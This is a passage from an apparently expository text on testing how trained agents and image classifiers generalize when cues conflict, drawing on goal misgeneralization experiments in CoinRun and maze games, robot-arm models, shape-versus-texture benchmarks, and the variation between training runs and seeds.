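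The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points over the script in collecting coins is too large to be luck. If the script also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, and the gap is more than eleven times that. The cause is less certain, because the two differ in more than their response to coins. The agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survived longer and passed more places where a coin might be. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap.

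The two figures don't rule out other explanations. If a skilled agent with no interest in the coin would collect it on q percent of levels, the coin's effect on the trained agent is 59.13 − q percentage points. The script's rate can't stand in for q, because the script isn't skilled. If q is 55.5, the coin attracts the agent a little, and if q is 59, it has almost no effect. If q is 62, the agent collects the coin less often than it would by ignoring it. Running the same trained network with the coin made invisible gives a better estimate of q, because only the sight of the coin changes.

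The number of coins an agent collects when it does pursue them is also a useful comparison. Armstrong and colleagues developed a method called ACE that used images from the test levels, without any rewards, to form two hypotheses about the goal, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. They trained one agent on the average of the two hypotheses, and another on the coin hypothesis alone after a human had picked it as the correct one.

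| Policy | Levels on which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE agent pursuing the coin | 71.70% |

Even the agent that pursued the coin missed it on more than a quarter of the levels. It scored only 16.2 points higher than the script, and the standard agent's score was less than a quarter of the way from the script's to this agent's. So a score of 59% doesn't mean that the agent pursued the coin more than half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a similar problem because some of their test levels had no solution, so they used agents trained only on conflict levels to find the highest score one could expect.

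The best evidence that the standard agent ignored the coin is its behavior in one level, where Armstrong and colleagues saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. An agent that was looking for the coin but had missed it would have turned back, as the ACE agent did in the same situation.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found a similar pattern in their own CoinRun agent. They let a second, expert agent take over whenever the first one's choice of action became uncertain. The expert took over most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when the first agent came to the coin in the middle of the level.

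### Offering two objects instead of moving one

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, avoided much of the baseline problem by giving agents a choice. They trained each agent in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some agents again with a different object. Each test maze contained two objects, and they recorded which one the agent reached first. If it reached neither within 200 steps, they recorded that as a separate outcome, so getting lost didn't count as a preference.

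They used 24 objects, including some with colors and shapes that the agents had never seen. This gave 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Brown and Young then asked whether an agent's choices fitted a single ranking. They gave each object a score and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score_A − score_B)))

so that two objects with equal scores each win half the time, and an object whose score is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

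This test of goal-directed behavior is more practical than the comparison of agents and devices because it requires only a record of choices. An agent that wandered at random would have no stable ranking. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

### Robots that reach for the old place

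The most direct successors to the moved-coin test are tests of robot arms. These arms are mostly controlled by vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The models learn by copying demonstrations instead of collecting reward, but the demonstrations can tie a goal to a place in the same way. *Grounded Action Model* (2026) explains that every task in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, has a fixed layout of objects in the training data. Recent models succeed on well over 90% of the ordinary tasks, according to *RageVLA* (2026).

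Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six such models after swapping the requested object with another one, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models closed it almost exclusively at the requested object's old place, which now held the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Some of these successes may have been accidental, because in two of the five tasks the requested object now lay where a different task's object had been in training. Excluding the doubtful cases left 29 successes.

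Recording the first grip also separates choosing an object from handling it skillfully. On one group of tasks with moved objects, SmolVLA went to the right object first in 88.8% of episodes but completed none of the tasks. Judged by task success alone, the model would have seemed unable to find the object.

A model may return to the old place for at least two reasons. It may recognize the scene and repeat the movement it learned there, or it may associate the object's name with the place where that object used to be. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the original task's location, so they were following the scene. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The swap had produced nearly the same behavior in five of the six models,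 although they were following different cues.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports a similar test. When the researchers moved the target and put another object in its old place, success fell from 97.2% to 22.25% for π0.5, the best of six models, and from 97.0% to 4.25% for OpenVLA-OFT. Adding an object that merely resembled the target in color or shape lowered success much less, so the extra object alone doesn't explain the fall. The models also touched only the wrong object far more often when it was in the target's old place. On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in all ten ordinary trials but only one of ten after the target was moved.

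Some failures of this kind come from limited capability rather than from following the wrong cue. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a 2026 system with a separate component for locating the target. The system succeeded less often when objects moved, even though the experimenters made sure that this component marked their new positions correctly. The part that controls the arm could not adapt its movements to those positions.

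### Agents built on language models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, on mazes drawn in text. They moved the goal by rotating or mirroring the maze, or by swapping the start and the goal. These changes preserve the maze's size, wall density and shortest route length, so a harder maze could not explain a drop in performance. They found no statistically significant difference in performance.

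This is weaker evidence than it may seem that language models avoid the CoinRun failure. The instructions stated the goal, and the researchers had not trained the model on mazes with the goal in one place, so it had no known habit that would conflict with the new position.

A second experiment did find that an object irrelevant to the task influenced the model's route. The model first had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs but still picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

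## How much of the shape-texture result comes from how the images are made and scored?

A large part of the result for the standard ResNet-50 comes from how the images are made and scored. The network classifies the images from Geirhos and colleagues by texture, but classifies the same images by shape once the texture around the object is removed. The difference between people and networks is more robust, although the design of the test probably enlarges it.

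### Texture behind the object

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, so an image of a cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin in the background. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favors texture answers in convolutional networks, which pool local evidence from every part of an image.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, measured how much the background matters. They tested one unchanged ResNet-50 on several versions of the Geirhos images and scored its answers in the usual way. Masking the background means replacing everything outside the object with plain white. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns use the network's shape bias to split the share of images it labeled by either cue into shape answers and texture answers.

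| Change to the images | Shape bias | Labeled by either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 65.8 | 14.1 | 51.7 |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2 | 58.8 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| Background masked | 66.3 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 22.3 |
| Masked, object at 50% of its size | 87.7 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 7.0 |
| Masked, object at 25% of its size | 89.1 | 42.7 | 38.0 | 4.7 |

Masking the background texture alone turned a texture preference into a shape preference. The drop in texture answers explains only part of this change, because the share of shape answers also tripled. The white background may have helped by making the object's outline stand out. Shape bias was 11 points lower with a landscape background, which also removed the conflicting texture from behind the object but gave the outline less contrast.

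Wolff and Wolff explain these results by signal strength, which they define as the number of pixels that represent a cue. Texture covers an object's area, while shape lies mostly along its edges, so texture loses pixels faster than shape as the object shrinks. A square 100 pixels wide has 10,000 pixels of texture and about 400 pixels of outline, a ratio of 25 to 1. At half the width, it has 2,500 and about 200, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. This fits the rise in shape bias from 66.3% to 87.7% when they halved the size of the masked objects.

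The researchers tested the same idea on simple artificial images with ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colored circles. Each class paired two features, such as a plus sign and a red circle, and a ResNet-18 learned to tell five such classes apart. The test images combined features from different classes, and the researchers counted how often the network chose each feature's class. It chose the classes of features with more pixels more often. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. They found no general advantage for color, shape or texture. A feature also had less influence if it varied more within its class, resembled a feature of another class or was missing from some training images.

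These experiments give better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The account amounts to "signal minus noise", without units or weights, so it can't predict how much shape bias a new set of images will produce.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found a similar trend in more networks, using a different scoring method. Their trials worked like those of Ritter and colleagues but set shape against texture instead of color. Each trial had an anchor image, a shape match and a texture match. The network's choice was the match closer to the anchor in the network's internal features, so every trial counted toward the score. Across six versions of the images, they faded the background texture to white.

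On the original images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials, compared with about 20% when researchers score its labels. On a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. The vision transformers and a network trained on head-camera footage from a young child chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. A self-supervised ResNet-50 did so in close to 100%.

Some of these shape choices may reflect overlap between the images. The shape match came from the same source photograph as the anchor and had the same size and position, and even untrained ResNet-50 networks usually chose it. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the objects in random positions, and all the networks still chose shape more often than texture. But shape bias was lower with unfamiliar shapes and textures, and some networks then chose texture more often than shape when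 the objects were large.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks and found that masking the backgrounds consistently increased shape bias. It did so by about as much as training a network on style-transferred images and testing it on images with unmasked backgrounds.

The original result is still more than an artifact, because people also saw the unmasked images and chose shape almost every time. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. That would be a real difference from human vision, but it would differ from giving an object's surface more weight than its outline, and tests with the unmasked images can't distinguish the two.

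### Contours in the texture and missing parts of the shape

The texture cue also contains some shape. Burgert and colleagues point out that it keeps color, contours and parts of silhouettes. This is obvious in the pictures of many bottles that served as a texture.

Kim and colleagues tested whether style transfer separates shape from texture by comparing accuracy across object classes. If it does, the classes whose shapes networks recognize best in the Geirhos images should also be the ones they recognize best as silhouettes and as edge drawings, and accuracy on texture should be unrelated to both. Accuracy on shape correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and accuracy on texture was related to accuracy on the pure shape images. Some answers counted as texture may therefore be responses to small contours, which would make networks seem more driven by texture than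 they are.

Some objects in the Geirhos images lack a part, such as the tip of a knife, so their shape cue is incomplete. When Wolff and Wolff left these images out, shape bias rose only from 21.4% to 23.2% with the original backgrounds, but from 66.3% to 72.8% with masked backgrounds.

Filled silhouettes lose even more because they erase everything inside the outline, such as a cat's eyes. This may explain why networks did not prefer shape in the filled silhouettes used by Baker and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues, but often do in masked style-transfer images. Tartaglini and colleagues add that a cutout from another photograph can carry recognizable features of the other object as well as its texture.

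*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested the effect of the missing inner detail directly. The researchers rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 angles, with 100 different textures for each view, on a black background. One set of 120,000 images showed only the outline filled with texture, while the other added shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another.

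Shading and shadows raised the five networks' average shape bias from 56% to 70%. Shape answers rose from 35% to 46% of images, and texture answers fell from 27% to 19%. People's accuracy at naming the shape improved less, from 87% to 92%, partly because they had less room to improve.

The researchers conclude that networks treat shading as one more surface pattern, similar to a texture, so the networks' gain from shading doesn't mean that they worked out the objects' three-dimensional form. Shading helped people only with unusual viewing angles, where their accuracy rose from 85% to 94%, but the networks gained more on ordinary views (12 points) than on unusual ones (8 points).

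The difference between two training methods is also smaller on the rendered images. With only the outline, a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary and style-transferred photographs had a shape bias of 58%, against 56% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On the Geirhos images, Kim and colleagues list 37% for a network trained on such a mixture and 22% for the ordinary one. A training method's apparent effect on shape preference can therefore depend heavily on the test images.

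### What people recognize in the images

The human score of 95.9% has similar problems. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the Geirhos images. On average, participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%.

They also disagreed with one another about the textures. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

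Here P is the share of pairs of answers to the same image that agree, and P_chance is the share expected if people answered at random with the same overall frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used the 16 categories equally often, these values would mean two people agreed on the shape about 75% of the time and on the texture about 33%.

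People can't choose a cue they don't recognize, so these figures bear on the human shape bias. A person who recognizes 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures, and picks at random when both are recognizable, would have a shape bias of between 68% and 73%, depending on how often both cues are recognizable in the same image. Hard-to-recognize textures alone could explain a score of around 70%, but not one of 95.9%. The estimate is rough because Kim and colleagues' participants saw the images under different conditions from those in the Geirhos experiment.

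The answer buttons may account for some of the rest. In the Geirhos experiment, people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects. Burgert et al. and Tartaglini et al. both suspect that this steered people toward shape. Someone who noticed both a cat's outline and elephant skin, with no instructions about which to report, might have clicked on the icon that looked like the outline.

This criticism is plausible, but neither group tested it. Burgert and colleagues used written class names, but their images contained no conflicting cues. The study with rendered objects gives some indirect evidence, because its participants answered by pressing keys. They were still correct 87% of the time when asked to name the shape of an outline-only image, compared with 56% when asked to name its texture. So people's advantage with shape doesn't depend on icons, although the icons may have increased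 the number of shape answers when people were free to choose.

### What the ratio and the restricted labels hide

Even with perfect images, shape bias would not measure how well a network recognizes either cue, so it can rise while shape recognition gets worse. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the masked objects from half to a quarter of their original size, shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, although shape answers fell from 50.1% to 38.0% of images.

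If damage makes a texture-following network worse at everything, the network may appear to shift toward shape. A network that guesses at random names the shape about as often as the texture, so its shape bias is around 50%, more than twice that of a working ResNet-50.

Doshi and colleagues avoid the ratio by testing shape recognition without a competing texture. They made pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches are arranged to form two different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals, so it has to use the arrangement of the patches. Training on style-transferred images raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on this score. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

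The list of permitted answers is a separate problem. The Geirhos test uses only the ImageNet labels that belong to its 16 categories. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image, and rabbits are not among the permitted categories. The test then records "cat". If the image has a cat's shape, this counts as a shape answer, even though the network's top answer was "rabbit".

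Kim and colleagues calculated how often ImageNet-trained convolutional networks recognize the cues in the Geirhos images with and without this restriction on labels. With all labels allowed, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Restricting the labels raised these figures to 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

Those averages imply a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, but the two scores are much closer for the individual networks that Kim and colleagues list. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of just under 20% with all labels and 22% with the restricted list, and VGG-16 had 10% and 11%. The restriction overstates how well these networks recognize both cues, but it doesn't create their texture preference.

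### A replacement with separate cues

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, to address these problems together. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral.

The researchers made each shape image by cutting the object out of its background, blurring its interior to suppress the texture, and drawing the remaining contours as white lines on black. They made each texture image by cutting patches of four sizes from inside the object, avoiding its edges, and rearranging them. People recognized 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, far more than in the Geirhos images.

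The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. For N images of one kind,

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

where r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i. A correct top answer contributes 1, second place contributes 1/2, and hundredth place contributes 1/100. The benchmark computes one sensitivity from the shape images and another from the texture images, and then

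shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

For example, suppose the correct labels for three shape images rank 1st, 2nd and 4th. The shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. If the correct labels for three texture images rank 1st, 5th and 10th, the texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.43. Shape preference is then 57%. If only top answers counted, each cue would have one correct answer out of three, and shape preference would be 50%.

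The final step is still a ratio, so on its own it has the same weakness as shape bias. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities alongside it. The table compares four ResNet-50 networks. It lists their shape bias on the Geirhos images, calculated using the restricted labels, and their shape preference, calculated from the sensitivities.

| Training | Shape bias, Geirhos images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, REFINED-BIAS |
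|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| Images mixed and altered | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% |
| Ordinary and style-transferred images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| Adversarial, strong | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

The second row is a good reason to report sensitivities. This network learned from blends of training images, along with other alterations, and became much better at recognizing both cues, but its shape bias on the Geirhos images hardly changed.

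The two benchmarks disagree most about adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny changes to an image that are designed to cause errors. On the Geirhos images, it appears to produce a stronger shape preference than training on style-transferred images. On REFINED-BIAS, the network with strong adversarial training in the table recognizes both cues less well than the ordinary one and leans slightly toward texture. Across all 12 adversarially trained networks, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference.

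The Geirhos images and REFINED-BIAS also give opposite results for quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, shape bias on the Geirhos images rose while ordinary accuracy fell. On REFINED-BIAS, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, and so did shape preference. The rise on the Geirhos images may have happened only because the networks were closer to guessing, which would move a texture-following network's shape bias up toward 50%. If so, REFINED-BIAS better describes the effect of quantization.

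### Preference without a conflict

REFINED-BIAS has a basic limitation as a measure of preference, because each image contains only one of the two cues. Kim and colleagues argue that it still measures preference, since it identifies the information a network can use when a cue appears in pure form. But a network's ability to recognize each cue alone doesn't determine which one it follows when both are present.

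In the two-cue model, the network with weights of 2.0 on shape and 2.2 on texture recognizes either cue alone almost every time, so REFINED-BIAS would report no preference. Yet this network gives the texture answer on 84% of conflict inputs.

The benchmark also uses different object classes for shape and texture. It compares, for example, a network's recognition of hourglass contours with its recognition of strawberry patches, so the result depends on which classes the researchers picked for each cue. They tried to balance the difficulty, and people's accuracy on shape and texture differs less than it does for the Geirhos images. But ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave the correct top answer for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. That gap may come partly from the networks and partly from the choice of classes.

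White contours on black also look unlike the training photographs, the same weakness that led Geirhos and colleagues away from edge drawings. Kim and colleagues reply that networks recognize the cues in their images far more often than those in the Geirhos images. They achieved this partly by selecting classes with a distinctive shape or texture, and the results depend on that selection. When they repeated the analysis on less distinctive classes, none of the four training methods that should encourage shape had a statistically significant effect on preference, while adversarial training did. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, but it also means that their findings may not extend to the many objects that have neither a distinctive shape nor a distinctive texture.

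The main validation of REFINED-BIAS compared its results with its designers' predictions that four families of training methods would increase shape preference and that adversarial training would leave it unchanged. The results matched all five predictions, while results from the Geirhos images did not match all five. This shows that the benchmark responds to training as its designers expected, though two of the families contained only three networks each. The validation can't independently confirm that adversarial training leaves shape preference unchanged, because its designers assumed this when judging the benchmark.

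Other checks didn't depend on these predictions. For instance, the classes that networks recognized well from the shape images tended to be the ones they recognized well from depth maps, which record an object's three-dimensional form. Such checks support the claim that the images contain the intended cues, but they don't test whether the final ratio predicts behavior when cues conflict.

The opposite conclusions about adversarial training may therefore both be correct. Doshi and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training steadily raised shape bias on conflict images but did not improve recognition in their rearranged-patch test. A network could follow shape more often in a conflict because texture influences it less, without getting better at recognizing shapes.

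## Has the test named the right cue, and does the answer hold for other training runs?

A conflict test compares only the cues that the experimenter set against each other. If another property of the test inputs always goes along with one of them, the network may be following that property instead. In the two-cue model, suppose the network also uses a third cue, c, with weight w_c:

evidence = w_s·s + w_t·t + w_c·c + noise

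If c points to the same class as the texture on every conflict input, the network gives the texture answer whenever w_t + w_c > w_s. Even a network with w_t = 0 can then appear to follow texture. The contours that remain in the texture of style-transfer images may be such a cue. To separate t from c, the experimenter needs inputs on which they disagree. Follow-up tests of two game agents show how much separating cues can change the conclusion.

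### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to pass through the red line to reach it. They concluded that the agent had generalized by color rather than shape.

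Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They started with the original code and noticed that the agent often couldn't see the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

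They call the original result relatively weak for this reason, but a rough calculation is more favorable to it. If the two objects disappear independently, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent that goes to the only object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would choose the gem 65% of the time. If it always took the gem when both were visible, it would choose the gem 85% of the time. The observed 89% is much closer to 85%, so poor visibility probably doesn't explain the whole preference.

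Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler five-by-five maze without dead ends. They also redrew the objects, because the original gem and line were slightly different yellows and the red line had a few yellow pixels. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

They trained the first 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels. A trained agent reached an object in about four steps on average, so an agent that had lost its competence was easy to recognize.

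As in the CoinRun tests, the researchers used an invisible object to measure accidental contact. An agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the yellow line. Reaching one object first in 80% of levels therefore indicates a full preference for it, 50% indicates no preference, and 20% indicates a full preference for the other object.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but still found their way through the maze competently.

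### One color channel instead of yellow

The researchers next replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had been looking for yellow, the change should have made little difference, because neither line is yellow. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence.

The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue channel, so an agent can find a yellow line using only one channel. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

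| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, the goal in training | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line. Given a choice between the gem and a red line, it goes to the gem, so it seems to prefer color to shape. Given a choice between the gem and a green line, it sees both, and the line looks exactly as the goal did in training. If it goes to the line, it seems to prefer shape to color, although it still finds the goal the same way. For an agent that uses only the red channel, the results of the two tests are reversed.

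This account predicts similar results for red and green lines across many agents, but in the first experiment agents chose the gem over the red line much more consistently than over the green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the game's background pictures, which are not equally bright in all three channels. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike.

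They then made these agents choose between a red line and a green line. Both have the trained shape and neither is yellow, so neither of the original two cues could determine the choice. The agents split roughly evenly between the two lines, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels.

If the choice of channel also explains the original test, the agents that prefer the green line to the red line should be the ones that prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line is invisible in the green channel. The researchers tested this with a linear regression across agents:

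preference for gem over red line = a + b · (preference for green line over red line) + error

The fit had an R² of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. So 56% of the variation between agents in the test of color against shape was predictable from their preferences in a test where shape was the same on both sides.

### What the color channel doesn't explain

The other 44% is too large to be mostly measurement error, because with 1,000 levels per agent, the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 percentage points. It must come mainly from other differences between the agents or from a nonlinear relationship.

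Some agents may also have responded to shape. An agent that looked only for brightness in the green channel would have no reason to choose a green line over a yellow gem that was equally bright in that channel, yet many agents did. One agent preferred the green line to the red line. If it had relied only on color channels, it should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but it chose the red line, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

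Another result is still unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only the red channel contained the goal. They expected this to remove the ambiguity, but when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem.

Avoidance might partly explain the agents' choices. In other tests, some of these agents chose a red line over a blue or green one in more than 80% of levels, which is more often than if they had merely ignored the other line. The researchers suggest that the agents may have treated the other lines as walls. Some agents may likewise have avoided the yellow line because it contains green, which the goal in training did not. A choice between two objects doesn't by itself show whether an agent is seeking one or avoiding the other.

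"Color" and "shape" also each cover cues of very different strength. Brown and Young found that agents generally favored shape over color, the reverse of the yellow-gem result, but this depended on the object. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

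Brown and Young fitted a model that estimates how strongly each feature of a training goal carries over to new objects. The estimate was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, and 3.5 for diamonds, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. Red carries over less strongly than a cross but more strongly than a diamond, so a test with one line and one gem can't establish whether agents in general follow color or shape.

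### A wall the agent could walk through

Moving the coin in CoinRun separated it from the right-hand end of the level. But there is a wall at that end, so an agent that had learned to move right would still make the same moves as one that had learned to go to the wall.

Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or turn back if it overshoots. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and continued right through it, still moving to the right, every time, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%.

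This rules out the wall as the agent's destination, but the agent may be trying to get as far right as possible or may simply have a habit of moving right. A level where the only route to the right-hand end first led a long way left would distinguish the two, because only an agent trying to get as far right as possible would have a reason to take that route.

The same experiment showed that the two outputs of the agent's network were inconsistent with each other. One output is the policy, also called the actor, and the other is the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will still receive. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly.

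The researchers recorded the critic's estimate for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor then moved the agent past this point and through the wall.

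The actor and the critic thus followed different cues, although they share convolutional layers and have separate layers only on top. A likely reason is that they have different tasks. In training, the actor could collect the coin by always moving right, but the critic had to estimate how close the agent was to the end in order to predict the reward, and the wall is a good sign of that.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between actor and critic in agents trained on Procgen games. When the two had entirely separate networks, the actor's features contained 23% more information about which action the agent had taken and 20% less about which training level it was in than the features of a shared network. The critic's features contained 48% less about the action and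 35% more about the level. These figures don't apply directly to the CoinRun agent, which had shared layers, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an actor and a critic may favor different features even when they share a network.

A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimate would have concluded that the goal was the wall and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between the critic's estimate and the agent's behavior could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned to value the right thing.

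### The same training with a different seed

Even when a test identifies the right cue, the answer may hold for only one training run. In the maze experiments, the random seed alone determined whether an agent preferred the green line or the yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues had observed their result with several seeds, and it held for most agents when the alternative was a red line. With a green line, the training procedure produced no single typical preference.

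The same thing happens in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the pretrained model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data.

The researchers then used sentence pairs in which shared words suggest one answer and grammar another. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, so how much the seed matters also depends on the conflict being tested.

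Sometimes the runs fall into two separate groups. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from 50 seeds to turn statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main one. The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does".

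Every network was perfect on ordinary test sentences. With some mixtures of training sentences, the runs that settled on a stable rule scored close to either 0% or 100% on the conflict sentences, so an average of 50% would describe none of these networks. With another training set, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule, so the seed doesn't always matter.

Other results vary less, such as the shape bias of the 15 image classifiers that Ritter and colleagues trained. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five language model sizes and found only two outliers among the 50 runs. But it identified them by accuracy on ordinary benchmark tasks, not on conflict inputs.

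Rare exceptions are harder to find. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and gave each agent 11 choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. The researchers were likely to find some oddities because they searched a large set of results, but a strong preference across 1,000 levels isn't a statistical accident. How often such agents occur is very uncertain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

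### How many runs a claim needs

A claim about one network requires only that network and enough test inputs. For example, the 89% preference for the yellow gem is based on 102 trials, which give a margin of error of about six percentage points. More trials would reduce that margin.

A claim about a training procedure covers all the networks that the procedure might produce, so the sample size is the number of training runs. Suppose the true preference varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and the experimenter tests R runs on n inputs each. The standard error of the average preference is then at most

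SE = √(σ²/R + 0.25/(R·n))

where 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a choice between two options. If σ is 0.2, testing one agent on 1,000 levels gives a standard error of 0.20. Testing ten agents on 100 levels each gives 0.065, with the same total number of tests. Further levels would hardly improve the first estimate, because nearly all of its uncertainty comes from having only one run.

Even when a few training runs all give the same result, a large minority of runs could behave differently. If a share f of all runs would behave differently, the probability that R runs include none of them is (1 − f)^R. At the 95% confidence level, five runs with the same result are compatible with up to 45% of all runs behaving differently. The table shows how many runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one exception.

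| Share of runs that behave differently | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | About 1,500 |

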